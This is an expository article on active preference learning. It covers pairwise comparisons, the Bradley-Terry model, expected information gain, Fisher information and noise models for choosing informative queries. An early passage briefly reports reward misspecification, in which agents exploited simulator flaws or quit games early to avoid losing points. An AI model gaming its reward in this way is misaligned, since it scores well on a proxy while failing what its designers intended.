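# Information Value of Pairwise Comparison Queries in Active Preference Learning

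## Learning a reward function from comparisons

Active preference learning is a way to learn what a person wants from a machine by asking them a series of comparison queries. Each query shows the person two behaviours, such as two ways for a car to change lanes or two answers to the same prompt, and asks which is better. The method is called "active" because an algorithm chooses each pair based on the answers so far. Roboticists use it to tune how robot arms and vehicles move. Language model developers collect the same kind of answer for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training stage that steers a model towards responses people prefer, but they often don't choose the pairs actively.

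The goal is to learn a reward function, which takes a piece of behaviour and returns a number for how good it is. In ordinary reinforcement learning, where a program improves by trial and error, an engineer writes the reward function in advance. That is easy for a game with a points total and hard for most other tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), which scaled comparison queries up to large neural networks, gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. The engineer would have to define success in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a rough approximation can lead to behaviour that scores well but that nobody intended. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, list cases of this, including agents that exploited flaws in their simulator and agents that quit a game early to avoid losing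 points.

### Why people compare instead of scoring

If nobody can write the reward function down, people have to supply the information some other way. Demonstrating the behaviour can be difficult, and people may not want a robot to behave as they do. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) points out that it is hard to manually control a robot arm with many joints or a car in an aggressive manoeuvre. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2023) cites driving research in which people preferred a car that drove more timidly than they did.

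People could also score each behaviour, but comparing can be faster and more accurate. In principle, scores should give more information, because a score out of 100 has about a hundred possible values, a comparison has only two, and anyone with two scores can work out the comparison. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested this in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* using Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They gave each of seven tasks to 100 people, randomly assigned to a scoring or a comparing version, and then converted the scores into comparisons. Comparing was faster and produced fewer errors in all seven tasks. People who compared the areas of two circles chose wrongly 6% of the time, while people who estimated the areas put them in the wrong order 18% of the time. For distances between cities, the error rates were 17% for comparing and 46% for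 scoring, and the median times for the whole task were 84 and 305 seconds. The difference in error rates was sometimes small, as with advertising taglines (29% against 31%), where there was no true answer and "error" meant disagreement between people.

The theoretical argument for scores fails because people do not compare two items by scoring each one and subtracting. Scores are also poorly calibrated, since one person's 70 is another's 50 and the same person's standard drifts over an afternoon. However, in the statistical analysis by Shah and colleagues, estimation error falls at the same rate with the number of answers under either method, so comparisons give better estimates only when their noise is low enough. They advise running a small pilot on items with known values to see which method works better.

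More recent studies have found similar results. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), comparing took human annotators a median of 1.92 minutes, against 4.73 for filling in a rubric (a list of criteria graded one by one), and gave better results. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports that raters agreed more and worked slightly faster when comparing, though it had only eight participants.

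One objection to learning from comparisons is that they do not show how much better the winner is. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, consider a choice between correcting a factual error on one prompt and improving the style on another. Comparisons within each prompt show that both changes are improvements, but not which matters more. They prove that no algorithm using only such ordinal data can reliably find the model people would most prefer. To supply the missing information, they collected 25,000 judgments of how much people would pay for a better response. Common practice, by contrast, leaves out preference strength. According to Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, some early language-model projects had annotators rate the strength of a preference on an eight-point scale, then reduced each rating to which response was preferred before training.

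### Trajectories, features and weights

Each query compares two trajectories, which are recorded or simulated stretches of behaviour. Formally, a trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, ξ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_T, a_T). For a car, the state might include position and speed, and the action might include steering and throttle. Trajectories can be as short as the one- to two-second clips in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. For a language model, the corresponding object is a response to a prompt.

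A trajectory is a long list of numbers, most of them irrelevant to whether anyone likes it. Many methods therefore begin by boiling it down to a few features, which form a vector φ(ξ). In the driving simulator that Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, use, the features measure distance to the closest lane, speed, heading angle and distance to the other car. The usual assumption is then that the reward is linear in the features:

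R(ξ) = w·φ(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + … + w_dφ_d(ξ)

The designer chooses the features and the person's preferences determine the weights w, so learning the reward function means estimating d numbers, four in the driving case.

Linearity is a strong assumption. Bıyık and colleagues describe a robot playing a kind of mini-golf with eight targets, each worth a different amount to the person. A linear reward needs roughly one feature per target, the distance to it, while a nonlinear reward needs only the speed and angle of the shot. Neural networks can represent such nonlinear rewards, but they have many more parameters and, according to the same paper, often need tens of thousands of queries. Linear rewards can still be used with language models. *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, applies the same mathematics to them by using the activity in a network's last layer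 as the features.

### The Bradley-Terry model

To learn from an answer one needs a rule connecting rewards to choices. Write x = φ(A) − φ(B) for the feature difference of a pair. The reward gap R(A) − R(B) is then w·x, and the Bradley-Terry model gives the chance that the person picks A:

P(A preferred) = σ(R(A) − R(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·x))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* sets out the simple idea behind the formula, which is that each item has a positive strength p, and A beats B with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B). Writing each strength as e raised to the item's reward and dividing the numerator and denominator by p_A gives the logistic form. Elo ratings in chess use the same principle, with the difference between two ratings predicting who wins.

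If A and B have equal rewards, the model gives A a 50% chance of being preferred. That chance rises to 73% when A's reward is higher by 1, 88% when it is higher by 2, and 98% when it is higher by 4. Under this model, mistakes happen mostly when the rewards are close. Real annotators also make mistakes on obvious comparisons, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* allows for this by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random.

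The formula uses only the gap between rewards, so adding a constant to every reward changes nothing, and no number of comparisons can reveal the absolute level of R. Doubling every weight in w makes the person's choices more consistent without changing which items they prefer, so Biyik and colleagues restrict w to length 1 or less. Contrary to the objection from Whitfill and Slocum, Bradley-Terry does recover how much better one item is, by inferring it from how reliably people choose that item. This assumes that people's reliability tracks their strength of preference, which the answers alone do not establish.

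### One Bayesian update

Before the first query the learner holds a prior, a probability distribution p(w) over possible weights. After an answer y, Bayes' rule turns it into a posterior:

p(w | y) ∝ P(y | w) · p(w)

The update multiplies the probability of each candidate w by the probability of the observed answer given w, then rescales the products to sum to one.

Suppose there are two features, speed and distance from the other car, and two equally likely candidate weight vectors: w = (1, 0), under which the person cares only about speed, and w = (0, 1), under which they care only about distance. The query compares trajectory A with trajectory B, which is one unit slower and passes two units further from the other car, so the feature difference is x = (1, −2). The person picks B. The probability of this answer was 27% under the first candidate, where A's reward is higher by 1, and 88%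 under the second, where B's reward is higher by 2. The answer therefore lowers the probability of w = (1, 0) from 50% to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.88), or about 23%.

The posterior then serves as the prior for the next answer. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) explicitly states the assumption behind this step, that the answers are independent given the reward function. This assumption fails if the person tires or changes their mind partway through.

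With continuous weights, there are infinitely many candidates and no simple formula for the posterior, so Biyik and colleagues approximate it with 1,000 sampled values of w. For neural networks, a common substitute is an ensemble of several networks, each trained on a different resampling of the answers. If their predictions for a pair differ, the reward is still uncertain.

### The active learning loop

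With these pieces in place the procedure is short.

1. Fit the posterior to the answers so far, or start from the prior if there are none.
2. Go through the candidate pairs and give each a number for how much its answer should help. The formula for that number is the selection rule.
3. Show the person the pair with the highest number and record the choice.
4. Update the posterior and return to step 2, until the budget of questions runs out. The average of w under the final posterior is the estimate.

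The lecture slides describe one such run in a driving simulator. The car drove erratically before any queries, followed its lane after 30 and avoided collisions after 70.

The person has to wait while the computer runs steps 1 and 2, and participants in one earlier robotics study complained about the wait. Biyik and colleagues therefore choose queries in batches, usually ten at a time, and update only after the whole batch. The learner then cannot use the earlier answers in a batch to choose the later queries, so it needs more queries overall.

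Methods for choosing queries are useful only if they outperform the random baseline, which draws pairs uniformly at random. Active selection often beats random selection in other branches of machine learning. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) gives an example in which a program learns to tell baseball articles from hockey articles. After 30 labels, its accuracy was 81% when it chose which articles to ask about and 73% when the articles were chosen at random. Comparisons are harder in one respect, because the same person may answer the same query differently on two occasions, whereas an article's topic doesn't change.

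### Where the pairs come from

Step 2 requires a supply of candidate pairs, which matters as much as the selection rule. The simplest supply is a pool, a fixed set of trajectories or pairs. The learner can rank the whole pool before each query, but it cannot ask about anything outside it. Biyik and colleagues build their pool by sampling random trajectories in a simulator, so they could always generate more, which isn't possible for someone who has only a log of last year's driving or a stored set of model responses.

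The behaviour to be compared can also come from the agent as it trains. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the agent practises against the current estimate of the reward, and the clips for comparison come from that practice, so the questions change as the agent improves. Language-model developers call such data "on-policy", where a policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. Lambert considers it particularly important that the responses come from the model in training or a closely related one, but admits that there is little public evidence for this.

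In query synthesis, the learner constructs new items to ask about. Sadigh and colleagues did this for driving by searching over continuous trajectories for the most useful pair that was physically possible for the car. The search is slow because it has to choose every control input in both trajectories. Query synthesis can also produce questions that make no sense to a person. Settles recounts a 1992 project in which a network learning to read handwriting generated images for people to label, and many of them were hybrids that contained no recognisable character.

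### What an answer costs

Contractors in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* took three to five seconds to compare two short video clips. The simulated robot tasks used 700 queries and the Atari games 5,500, which required between half an hour and five hours of human time per experiment. Comparing two long responses to a technical prompt takes longer, because someone has to read both and may need training to judge them. Lambert estimates that a smaller contract for language-model preference data costs about $500,000 over six weeks, and the buyer may largely discard the early batches. He notes that many newer teams use AI-generated judgments instead. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) call the cost of preference data a bottleneck, especially in expert fields and in languages or subjects with little existing data.

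The cost of each answer matters because an answer provides at most one bit of information, and noise in people's choices usually keeps it well below that. Some pairs are more informative than others, but current work disagrees about which ones. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) selects near-ties on the grounds that they are the most ambiguous, while Melikidze and colleagues favour pairs with a large predicted difference in quality. A fixed dataset also limits what can be learned, whichever pairs are selected. If every car in the pool drives at the same speed, the speed entry of every feature difference is zero, so no selection rule can reveal how much the person cares about speed.

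## How many bits one answer can carry

Measuring what an answer is worth requires a measure of uncertainty. The standard one is entropy, which for a quantity Y with possible values y is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Entropy is measured in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. If the coin has an 88% chance of landing on one side, the entropy is 0.53 bits, and if it is certain to land on one side, the entropy is 0. A quantity with n equally likely values has an entropy of log₂ n bits, which is the maximum for n values.

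### Expected information gain

Write θ for the unknown reward function (with a linear reward, θ is the weights w) and Y for the person's answer. The learner has to choose a question before it sees the answer, so it averages over the possible answers:

I(θ;Y) = H(θ) − E[H(θ | Y)]

This is the expected information gain, or mutual information, which equals the learner's current uncertainty about the reward function minus its average uncertainty after the answer. The expected gain is never negative, but a single answer can leave the learner less certain than before. Suppose the learner gives 90% probability to a hypothesis under which the person picks A 88% of the time, and 10% to one under which they pick B 88% of the time. If the person picks B, the probabilities become 55% and 45%, and the entropy rises from 0.47 to 0.99 bits.

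Computing the gain in this form is slow, because the learner needs a new posterior for each possible answer to each candidate pair. In the simulations that Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, ran, there were 500,000 candidate pairs, which would mean a million hypothetical posteriors before every question. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, avoid this by rearranging the formula. By Bayes' rule,

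p(θ | y) / p(θ) = p(y | θ) / p(y)

so the two ratios have the same average logarithm. On the left, that average is H(θ) − E[H(θ | Y)], the expected information gain. On the right, it is the same expression with θ and Y swapped. Therefore

I(θ;Y) = H(Y) − E[H(Y | θ)]

The first term is the learner's uncertainty about what the person will answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the reward function, which comes from noise in the person's choice. The learner can compute both terms from the current posterior alone. It samples several sets of reward weights from the posterior and computes the probability that the person chooses A under each set. It then takes the entropy of the average probability and subtracts the average of the individual entropies.

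Houlsby and colleagues call their method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, because the information gain is largest when the candidate reward functions make confident predictions that contradict one another. The method is still used in robotics, where *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) selects its comparison queries by the same information gain.

We can check the rearranged formula on the driving query from the earlier example of a Bayesian update. The two hypotheses, reward gaps of +1 and −2, were equally likely, so the learner started with 1 bit of uncertainty. The person has a 57% chance of picking B, which leaves 0.78 bits, and a 43% chance of picking A, which leaves 0.58. On average 0.70 bits remain, so the expected gain is 0.30 bits. The rearranged formula gives the same result, 0.98 − 0.68 = 0.30.

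### The one-bit cap

A two-way answer has an entropy of at most 1 bit, and the noise term cannot be negative, so no comparison can provide more than 1 bit of information. A comparison reaches this limit only if the learner gives each answer a 50% chance and the person would answer with certainty whatever their reward function turns out to be. Bıyık and colleagues contrast two queries. The first comes close to the limit because half of the candidate reward functions make A almost certain and the other half make B almost certain. In the second, every candidate gives each answer a 50% chance. The learner is equally unsure of the answer in both cases, but the second query provides no information about the reward function.

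Under the Bradley-Terry model, a comparison never reaches the cap, because any finite reward gap leaves some chance of a mistake. The table shows how close a comparison can get with two equally likely hypotheses.

| Reward gap under each hypothesis | Chance of A under each | H(Y) | E[H(Y given θ)] | Information (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +0.2 and −0.2 | 55% and 45% | 1 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
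| +2 and −2 | 88% and 12% | 1 | 0.527 | 0.473 |
| +6 and −6 | 99.8% and 0.2% | 1 | 0.025 | 0.975 |
| +2 and +2 | 88% and 88% | 0.527 | 0.527 | 0 |

In the first three rows, the hypotheses disagree about which item is better, and the learner cannot predict the answer at all. The information still varies by a factor of more than 100, entirely because of the noise term. For small gaps, the information grows with the square of the gap, so halving the gap cuts the information to a quarter.

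These figures are also upper limits when there are more than two hypotheses. If the gap is at most 2 in either direction under every candidate reward function, the first term is at most 1 and the second is at least 0.527, so the answer carries at most 0.473 bits.

### Why most answers carry less

The learner gains almost nothing from an answer it could have predicted. If one car stays on the road and the other drives into a wall, every plausible reward function favours the same car. The answer in the last row of the table is less predictable, since the person will pick B 12% of the time, but B is equally likely under both hypotheses and so gives no reason to prefer either.

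When two items are nearly identical, nobody can predict the answer, but the learner gains almost no information from it. The utility gap is close to zero under every hypothesis, so the person chooses more or less at random. A rule that selects questions only because their answers are uncertain can therefore choose useless ones.

Careless answers lower the limit further. If people answer at random 10% of the time, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* assumed, half of those answers are right by luck, which leaves a 5% error rate on even the most obvious comparison. The entropy of a 95–5 choice is 0.29 bits, so under this assumption no answer can carry more than 0.71 bits.

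Noise also comes from differences the person doesn't notice. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the items are close in value from those that are hard because the difference is hidden, as when a fluent answer contains a subtle error. In Xing's model, the reward gap is multiplied by an attention factor β before it enters the logistic function. If β is zero and the person has no default leaning, the answers split 50–50 and carry 0 bits about the reward, even if one item is far better. When attention is low, the information falls with the square of β, so a person with a tenth of the attention has to answer about 100 times as many questions to provide the same information. The Bradley-Terry model treats both kinds of difficulty as a small reward gap, and they can't be told apart from the answers alone.

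Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the responses of two language models. If attention varies between pairs, the votes can contain cycles that one score per model cannot reproduce. Cycles made up 4.2% of the variation in the votes, compared with the 2.5% that sampling noise alone would produce on average. The excess fits the theory but does not confirm it, because pooling different voters and prompts can also create cycles. Fitting one score per model lost only about 0.003 bits per comparison.

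*Asking Smarter Questions* addresses the attention problem by modeling it. It gives each feature an attention factor on each query, which the robot sets according to what it expects the person to attend to. The information figures are then only as accurate as that expectation, and any choice model has the same limitation.

### What an answer leaves out

A comparison also leaves out details that a person watching the two trajectories could easily have reported, such as which moment mattered. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, contrasts comparisons with demonstrations, where the learner sees what the person does at every time step. Someone who prefers one lane change to another may have disliked the other's late braking, or its speed throughout. The answer is the same in both cases, so the learner has to spread the credit over the whole feature difference until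 other queries distinguish the explanations.

The answer also omits the size of the gap in reward between the two options. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık et al., 2021) compares which weight vectors remain possible after one answer from a person who makes no mistakes. Choosing A rules out every weight vector that favours B, leaving those on one side of a plane. If the person could also report the exact size of the gap, the remaining weights would lie on a single plane. The Bradley-Terry model infers the size from how consistently people choose, but this takes many answers.

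Finally, anything that is the same for both items cancels in the reward gap, such as a constant added to every reward or a feature on which the two items match. In their mini-golf study, Bıyık and colleagues fix the constant by setting the reward of one arbitrary trajectory to zero. For language models, any part of the reward that depends only on the prompt also cancels when both responses answer that prompt.

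### Other answer formats

The cap on bits per answer rises with the number of possible answers. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), which studies how to select among finished training runs, proves the general rule that choosing one of N fixed candidates conveys at most log₂ N bits. The paper also points out that a few bits of selection can make a large difference to the final score.

| Format | Possible answers | Most it can carry (bits) |
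| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparison of two items | 2 | 1 |
| Comparison with an "about equal" option | 3 | 1.58 |
| Label for one item (bad, neutral or good) | 3 | 1.58 |
| Best of 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Slider with 21 positions | 21 | 4.39 |
| Full ranking of 4 | 24 | 4.58 |

The same formula gives the gain for all of these. *Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026), for example, proves it for a three-way answer in a system that asks experts about cause and effect.

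A ranking of K items has K! possible orders, so it can carry at most log₂ K! bits. Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, model a ranking as a series of choices, in which the person picks the best item, then the best of the rest, and so on. For four items, the limits for each choice add up to log₂ 4 + log₂ 3 + log₂ 2 = 4.58 bits. A ranking of four items also settles six pairwise comparisons, but it carries fewer than six bits because some comparisons follow from others (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C).

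Rankings can also supply information that pairwise comparisons lack. Myers and colleagues consider answers from several people with different reward functions, with no record of who gave which answer. In some cases, no number of pairwise comparisons can separate the reward functions, but rankings can if they are long enough. Their guarantee covers two reward functions when each query ranks at least six items.

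These formats take more effort to answer. Picking the best of four trajectories gives at most 2 bits, the same limit as two ordinary comparisons of separate pairs, which take the same amount of watching. A full ranking gives more information from the four trajectories but takes more thought. *Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured the trade-off on a simpler task, teaching a program to tell positive words from negative ones. Its richer formats include labels as well as a choice or ranking, so the limits are higher than in the table above: 3 bits for picking from four words and, by the paper's formula, 6.9 for ranking them (the paper's summary gives 4.3).

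| Format | Seconds per answer | Answers needed for 75% accuracy | Total time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label one word | 4.4 | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Pick from four words and label the pick | 6.5 | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four words and mark where the positive ones end | 17.3 | 191 | 55 minutes |

Ranking needs the fewest answers by far, but picking takes slightly less time overall. The total times are rough because they were calculated by multiplying response times from real people by answer counts from simulated ones. The items were words, which take almost no time to read. With long videos or responses, where most of the effort goes into watching or reading, ranking would probably compare better.

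Wilde and colleagues tested a slider that lets people show how strongly they prefer one trajectory over another. In a driving simulation with ten features, they measured alignment, the cosine similarity between the learned weights and the true ones, where 1 is perfect. After 20 queries chosen for information gain, alignment was 0.86 with the slider and 0.77 with a three-way choice that included "about equal". With random queries, alignment was 0.75 with the slider and 0.64 with the three-way choice, so the slider with random queries did almost as well as the three-way choice with queries chosen for information gain.

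The results with real people were more mixed. The slider data predicted later answers better, but participants did not rate the resulting robot behaviour significantly higher, and they found the three-way choice slightly easier. Real users were also imprecise with the slider. On a scale from −1 to 1, the simulations assumed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, but the researchers used 0.35 for real users, based on pilot trials. At that level a typical error covers several slider positions, so the slider provides much less than its 4.39 bits.

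A different weakness of labels for single items is that they don't rank items with the same label. Bıyık describes an exoskeleton project in which the wearer labels each gait and also compares it with the previous one. The labels quickly identify the uncomfortable gaits, but only the comparison shows which of two good gaits is better.

### Whether one bit is little

One bit per answer is arguably plenty. Twenty answers that each rule out exactly half of the remaining hypotheses can identify one among 2²⁰, or just over a million. Twenty comparisons would take less than two minutes at the three to five seconds each that contractors needed to compare short video clips.

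A million hypotheses, or about 20 bits, allow only about 32 possible values for each weight when there are four features, as in the simplest driving simulator. Ten features at the same resolution need 50 bits, and a reward model that uses the last layer of a language model can have thousands of features.

The argument also assumes that some pair always splits the remaining hypotheses in half, and that the person answers without error. These assumptions can conflict. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a household robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, when the right speed could be anything from 0 to 10 metres per second. Asking whether 4.9 or 5.1 is better splits the range exactly in half, but people can't tell the two speeds apart.

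Suppose the reward falls by 1 for every metre per second away from the person's ideal speed. The rewards for 4.9 and 5.1 then differ by 0.2 for almost everyone, so the answer carries about 0.007 bits. A choice between 1 and 9 splits the range at the same point but carries about 0.76 bits, since most people would clearly prefer one or the other. It falls short of a full bit because people whose ideal speed is close to 5 are nearly indifferent. Later questions have to separate speeds that are closer together, so this problem gets worse as learning goes on.

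If every answer carried 0.47 bits, collecting 20 bits would take at least 43 answers, and at 0.007 bits it would take nearly 2,800. Xing proves a related limit for any method of learning from such answers, including methods that choose each question based on earlier answers. The more hypotheses there are, the more total information the answers must carry before the learner can reliably name the right one, so even a large number of answers may not be enough if each carries very little.

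## What makes one pair more informative than another

In the plate-reaching example, a choice between speeds of 1 and 9 metres per second carries about a hundred times as much information as a choice between 4.9 and 5.1. The formula for expected information gain produces these figures but doesn't show which properties of a pair matter. For a linear reward, an approximation that starts from the Fisher information of a single answer does show them.

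### The Fisher information of one answer

Fisher information measures how precisely an answer determines the weights near a given value. If a small change to a weight would make the person's answers much less likely, those answers reveal a lot about that weight. The standard measure is the curvature of the log probability of an answer.

Let x be the feature difference, p = σ(w·x) the chance that the person picks A, and y the answer, which is 1 for A and 0 for B. The log probability of the answer is

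log P(y | w) = y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)

The slope of the logistic function is p(1 − p), so the first derivative with respect to w simplifies to (y − p)x and the second to −p(1 − p)xxᵀ. The answer y has dropped out, so the curvature is the same whichever item the person picks. Reversing the sign gives the Fisher information:

F = p(1 − p)xxᵀ

Here xxᵀ is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is xᵢxⱼ. It holds information only in the direction of x. In the earlier driving query, x was (1, −2). Adding 2 to the weight on speed and 1 to the weight on distance leaves the reward gap for that query unchanged, so answers to it can't distinguish the new weights from the old ones, however many times it is asked.

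### The gain from a pair

Suppose the posterior is roughly Gaussian, with a covariance matrix Σ that records how uncertain each weight is and how the weights vary together. The inverse of Σ is the precision of the posterior, and each answer adds its Fisher information to the precision. The entropy of a Gaussian depends on the volume of the region where the plausible weights lie, which the determinant of Σ measures. The lecture slides *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* apply a standard identity for determinants to find how much one answer shrinks that volume:

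gain = log(1 + p(1 − p)xᵀΣx)

Half of this, with base-2 logarithms, approximates the expected information gain in bits.

The term xᵀΣx is the posterior variance of the reward gap, which is large when x points in a direction where the posterior is wide. The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of the answer. It is ¼ when both answers are equally likely and falls towards zero as the answer becomes predictable.

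Suppose the learner's current estimate of the weights on speed and distance is (1, 1), with a variance of 0.1 for speed and 1 for distance. One pair differs by one unit of speed and another by one unit of distance. The predicted reward gap is 1 in both cases, so the answers are equally predictable, but the first pair provides 0.014 bits of information and the second provides 0.13. In a third pair, car A is one unit faster and one unit closer to the other car. These differences cancel, so the predicted gap is zero, and the pair provides 0.18 bits.

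A tie between two clearly different items can therefore be a very informative query. Nearly identical items still make a poor one, because x is close to zero. *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* (2019) points out that a comparison carries no information if x is exactly zero.

The formula has two weaknesses. First, it evaluates p at a single estimate of the weights, so it exaggerates the gain when the posterior is wide. For a predicted tie where the reward gap has a standard deviation of 1, it gives 0.16 bits, but the true figure is about 0.14. For the same predicted tie with a standard deviation above about 3.5, it gives more than 1 bit, which is impossible for a two-way answer. Second, p depends on the weights the learner is trying to find, so a set of questions that is best for some values of the weights may not be best for others. Statisticians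 call such a set "locally optimal". The usual remedy is to plug in the current best estimate, as *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) does, but that estimate may be poor early in learning.

### How large the difference should be

Scaling up the feature difference x between two items increases the information by lengthening x, but it also widens the reward gap, which reduces the information by making the answer more predictable. If a pair has a reward gap of 1 and its feature difference is multiplied by s, the gap becomes s and the Fisher information along x is proportional to s²σ(s)(1 − σ(s)).

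| Reward gap s | Chance of picking the better item | s²σ(s)(1 − σ(s)) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.002 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.28 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.09 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.005 |

The information peaks where s·tanh(s/2) = 2, at s ≈ 2.4. For small gaps, it grows roughly with s², as before. For large gaps, σ(s)(1 − σ(s)) shrinks exponentially, which outweighs the growth of s². Shen and colleagues compare pairs with large gaps to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which shows little about how good either player is. They recommend pairs with moderate reward differences.

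At the peak, the person picks the better item 92% of the time, although the common advice is to ask questions with a 50% chance of either answer. That advice fails when getting closer to 50% means making the two items more alike. It is correct for exams, the first example in the lecture slides, because a question's difficulty changes a student's odds of success but not the size of x, so only p(1 − p) is left to maximise. It is also correct for choosing among pairs whose feature differences are equally large and point in equally uncertain directions.

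### An answer as a cut

Geometrically, each possible weight vector is a point in space. The points where A and B tie satisfy w·x = 0 and form a plane through the origin, perpendicular to x (a hyperplane if there are more than three weights). An answer from someone who never makes mistakes rules out every weight vector on one side of this plane.

A noisy answer blurs the cut. The Bayesian update multiplies the probability of each point by a number close to 1 far into the favoured side, ½ on the plane, and close to 0 far into the other side. A longer x makes this transition sharper.

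A good cut has half of the posterior on each side and most of it far from the plane, where answers are reliable. It therefore runs through the middle of the posterior, perpendicular to its longest dimension. A lengthwise cut also leaves two equal halves, but every point is then close to the plane, so answers are less reliable.

*Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons* (Canal, Massimino et al., 2019) proves a version of this for an ideal-point model, in which items and people are points in the same space and people prefer items closer to them. The dividing plane then runs halfway between the two items and doesn't have to pass through the origin. For a query that splits the posterior equally, the guaranteed information rises toward 1 bit as the posterior's spread across the plane increases. A plane through the posterior mean is nearly as good and easier to find. For such a plane,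 when the spread is large, each answer has a probability within about 0.14 of one half, and the guaranteed information approaches 0.95 bits.

### How noise depends on distance

The sharpness of the cut depends on how reliably people answer, and researchers make different assumptions about this. In the ideal-point model of Canal and colleagues, the chance that a person at w prefers A is

P(A preferred) = σ(k(‖w − B‖² − ‖w − A‖²))

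where ‖w − A‖ is the distance from the person to item A, and k sets how reliable the answer is. They consider three settings for k. If k is constant, answers become more reliable as the items move apart, as in the Bradley-Terry model with a linear reward. If k is normalised, meaning divided by the distance between the items, reliability depends only on how far the person is from the plane. If k decays exponentially with the distance between the items, answers are most reliable when the items are half a unit apart and soon become random beyond that.

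Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, propose a fourth model. They argue that people struggle with items that are nearly identical and also with items so different that there is no common ground for comparing them. In their model, a person judges the squared distance to each item with an error proportional to that squared distance. The probability becomes

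P(A preferred) = σ((‖w − B‖² − ‖w − A‖²) / (ν√(‖w − B‖⁴ + ‖w − A‖⁴)))

where ν is the noise level. If both items are very far from the person, the errors are large compared with the difference in distance, so the answer is close to a coin toss. The fraction inside the logistic function can never exceed 1/ν, so even the clearest comparison leaves some doubt. At a noise level of 0.3, nobody picks the better item more than about 97% of the time.

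The choice of model can completely reorder the pairs by how informative they are. Suppose the person is equally likely to be one unit to the left or right of the midpoint, on the line joining the two items. The table gives the information in bits from three pairs under each model, with the models calibrated to agree on the middle pair.

| Distance between items | Constant | Normalised | Decaying | Error grows with distance |
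| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.007 | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.05 |

The learner's beliefs and the items are the same in every column, but the best pair depends on the noise model. It is the most distant pair under constant noise, the closest under decaying noise, and the middle one under the model of Nadagouda and colleagues. Under normalised noise, all three are equally good. Anyone who selects pairs by information gain relies on one of these assumptions, usually constant noise, because the Bradley-Terry model assumes it. Nadagouda and colleagues assume that very different items are hard to compare, which is plausible, but they don't measure it.

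### Constructing the best pair

Searching a pool for the best pair is slow, since even 500 items make 124,750 pairs. Nadagouda and colleagues instead calculate the best pair directly from the posterior, a method they call Info-Synth. They assume the posterior over the person's ideal point is Gaussian, with mean μ and covariance Σ, and consider the two terms of the information gain, H(Y) − E[H(Y | w)], separately.

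The first term is largest when each answer has a 50% chance. This holds when the pair's midpoint is μ, because each candidate then has an equally likely mirror image across μ that makes the opposite answer just as probable. The second term is smallest when most candidates make one answer or the other nearly certain, so the items should lie along the direction v in which the posterior is widest. The best pair is therefore μ + rv and μ − rv, where the distance r is still to be found.

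If r is too small, the items are nearly identical, and if it is too large, the errors in judging distance take over. A rough calculation gives

r ≈ √Tr(Σ)

where the trace Tr(Σ) is the total variance over all directions. With variances of 4 and 1 in two directions, r is about 2.2, so the items are about 4.5 units apart. The best value also depends on the noise level in practice, so Info-Synth uses this figure as a starting point and searches for r numerically. As the posterior narrows, r shrinks, and the questions become finer. One gap in the derivation is that it settles the midpoint before optimising the rest, so it doesn't rule out an off-centre pair that would do slightly better.

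Often the ideal pair doesn't exist in the dataset. Picking the closest available item to each half of the pair can produce a new pair with a quite different midpoint and direction. Nadagouda and colleagues therefore estimate how much information each substitute would lose. Write z for the coordinates of both items in one list and z* for the ideal pair. The information is at its maximum at z*, so its slope there is zero and the loss is approximately quadratic:

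I(z*) − I(z) ≈ ½(z* − z)ᵀM(z* − z)

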